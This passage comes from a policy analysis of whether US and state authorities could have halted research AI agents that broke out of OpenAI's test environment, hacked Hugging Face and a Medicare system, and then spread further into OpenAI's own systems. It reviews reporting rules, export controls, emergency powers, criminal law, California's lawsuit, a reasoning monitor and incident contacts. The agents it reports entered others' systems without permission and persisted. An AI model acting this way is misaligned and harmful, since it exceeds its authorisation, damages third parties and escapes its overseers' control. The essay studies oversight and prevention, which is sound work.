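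OpenAI might have been able to report the Medicare breach in its July answers, but only just. It would have had two days to get an entry from its security team's records into a form for the Commerce Department, and one of the questions would have had to be broad enough to cover the incident. Otherwise, the next notice was due on 15 October, five weeks after OpenAI told Australia about the breach. That notice would have listed training plans, and answers about safety would have followed in November.

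BIS's power to ask further questions is more promising. The proposed rule's open-ended list of topics included any activity or risk that raised national security concerns. BIS could request clarification only of an earlier answer, but under section 705 of the Defense Production Act it could send a separate demand at any time.

If BIS had demanded on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, that the company list every case in which its models had entered someone else's systems without permission, the usual 30-day deadline would have fallen on 21 August. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by then, so American officials would have learned of it from a complete answer 20 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The Act's confidentiality rules might have stopped BIS from sharing the answer, but an official could have urged OpenAI to contact Australia directly.

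BIS could have done this without the 2023 order or the quarterly rule, but there is no public sign that it did. This part of the emergency argument therefore supports the power to compel reports, which outlasted the order, more than the quarterly reporting the order would have added.

### What officials could lawfully have done

An official can try to persuade a company to stop a test within minutes and without a statute. To succeed, the official has to know something the company does not, or care more about it. On 27 June, OpenAI's own responders had full access to the logs and decided that the test could continue. An official with a summary of the same alert would have had trouble persuading them to stop it.

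BIS could have tried export controls, as it had against two Anthropic models in June, but they might not have stopped the test. The controls restrict access by foreign nationals, and an employer, unlike a company serving the public, knows its users' nationalities. OpenAI had limited the research model to a small number of its personnel, so an order might have excluded only the foreign nationals among them and left their American colleagues free to continue the test.

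Emergency economic powers fit even less well. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president can block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. It is hard to fit an American company's model attacking another company from an American research system into those conditions. The Act would be more useful if a foreign government stole a model's weights, since the president could then punish the thief, though not recover the weights. The Supreme Court's decision against Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same Act, suggests that judges would not read it broadly.

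Criminal law would also be hard to apply, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that somebody gained access intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI's agents acted without instructions to attack Hugging Face, and an agent cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant to seize computers as evidence, which might take a model offline, but they would need probable cause to believe that a person or company had committed a crime. Their case would be stronger if a company kept running its agents after learning what they were doing. A documented warning from officials could help prove that the company knew, even if the company ignored it.

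Officials can also protect the targets instead of stopping the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect vulnerable systems, but it cannot give such orders to Hugging Face, a foreign government or the company whose agents are loose.

A court can order a company to stop, and California has asked for something close to that. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).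 OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases, but a state has to bring them evidence, and in July most of it was on OpenAI's servers. The fines would also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each would owe $200,000.

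### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. Its security team had already begun containing the damage when OpenAI contacted the company, as OpenAI acknowledged in its July announcement.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly closed all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model at issue and models derived from it. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The company has not attributed any of these steps to a government order.

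No official needed a power to halt in late July, because OpenAI was already halting. Such a power might have mattered three weeks earlier. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, and over the next day it fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

An official who had the power to order a halt and had received a report of the 5 July compromise would have had six days to prevent the attack. But the official would have had to keep the tests closed even after OpenAI's engineers believed they had fixed the problem. That takes technical confidence as well as legal authority, and the resident inspector proposed by Wasil and his co-authors would be more likely to have that confidence than someone reading quarterly forms.

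OpenAI estimates that a system it has since deployed, which monitors models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate deserves some caution because the company is assessing its own product. If it is right, officials might have had only about a day to act. New York's 72-hour deadline, the fastest general deadline in the state laws, would be too slow for that. OpenAI is now building a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond to an alert.

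On 4 September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading labs to negotiate a safety pact with outside verification. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the pact to replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

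### How much time a known contact would save

Defenders can reply that a reporting system is useful in an emergency even if nobody can halt a model, because officials and companies already know whom to call. The Australian emails support this. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox, apparently because it had no better address, and the message then took nine days to be escalated. A named contact on each side could have reduced that to hours.

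It would have done much less about the other 83 days. OpenAI had not noticed the breach during the first 54, so it could not have called officials about it. The next 29 are harder to judge, since OpenAI may have spent them checking its findings or putting other cases first. An official OpenAI knew might have heard informally in August, but the 2024 rule would have created contacts in Washington rather than Canberra.

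In the United States, OpenAI had already been working with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, and it reportedly contacted the government soon after it understood what had happened. A mandate would have been more useful with a less cooperative company, because it would have guaranteed the government a channel.

The reply is stronger about what officials would have known beforehand. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The June 2026 order offers the government access to models before release, so officials relying on it might never have heard of this one. The 2023 requirement covered models in development whether or not the company planned to sell them. BIS could have learned from a report in May that OpenAI was developing a model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

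The same report would probably have been wrong about the danger. BIS would have asked how OpenAI protected its training and its weights against sophisticated threats, which mostly means keeping intruders out and is a different problem from containing the model. OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated and would presumably have told BIS so.

Prior knowledge might still have helped during three days in July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered the link to its own agents on 20 July, after they had spent the previous day breaking further into OpenAI's systems. An official with a list of the few companies running models capable of such an attack could have called each of them on 16 July and asked them to check their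 logs. Earlier reports would have made that list more complete, but any such list would have included OpenAI without them.
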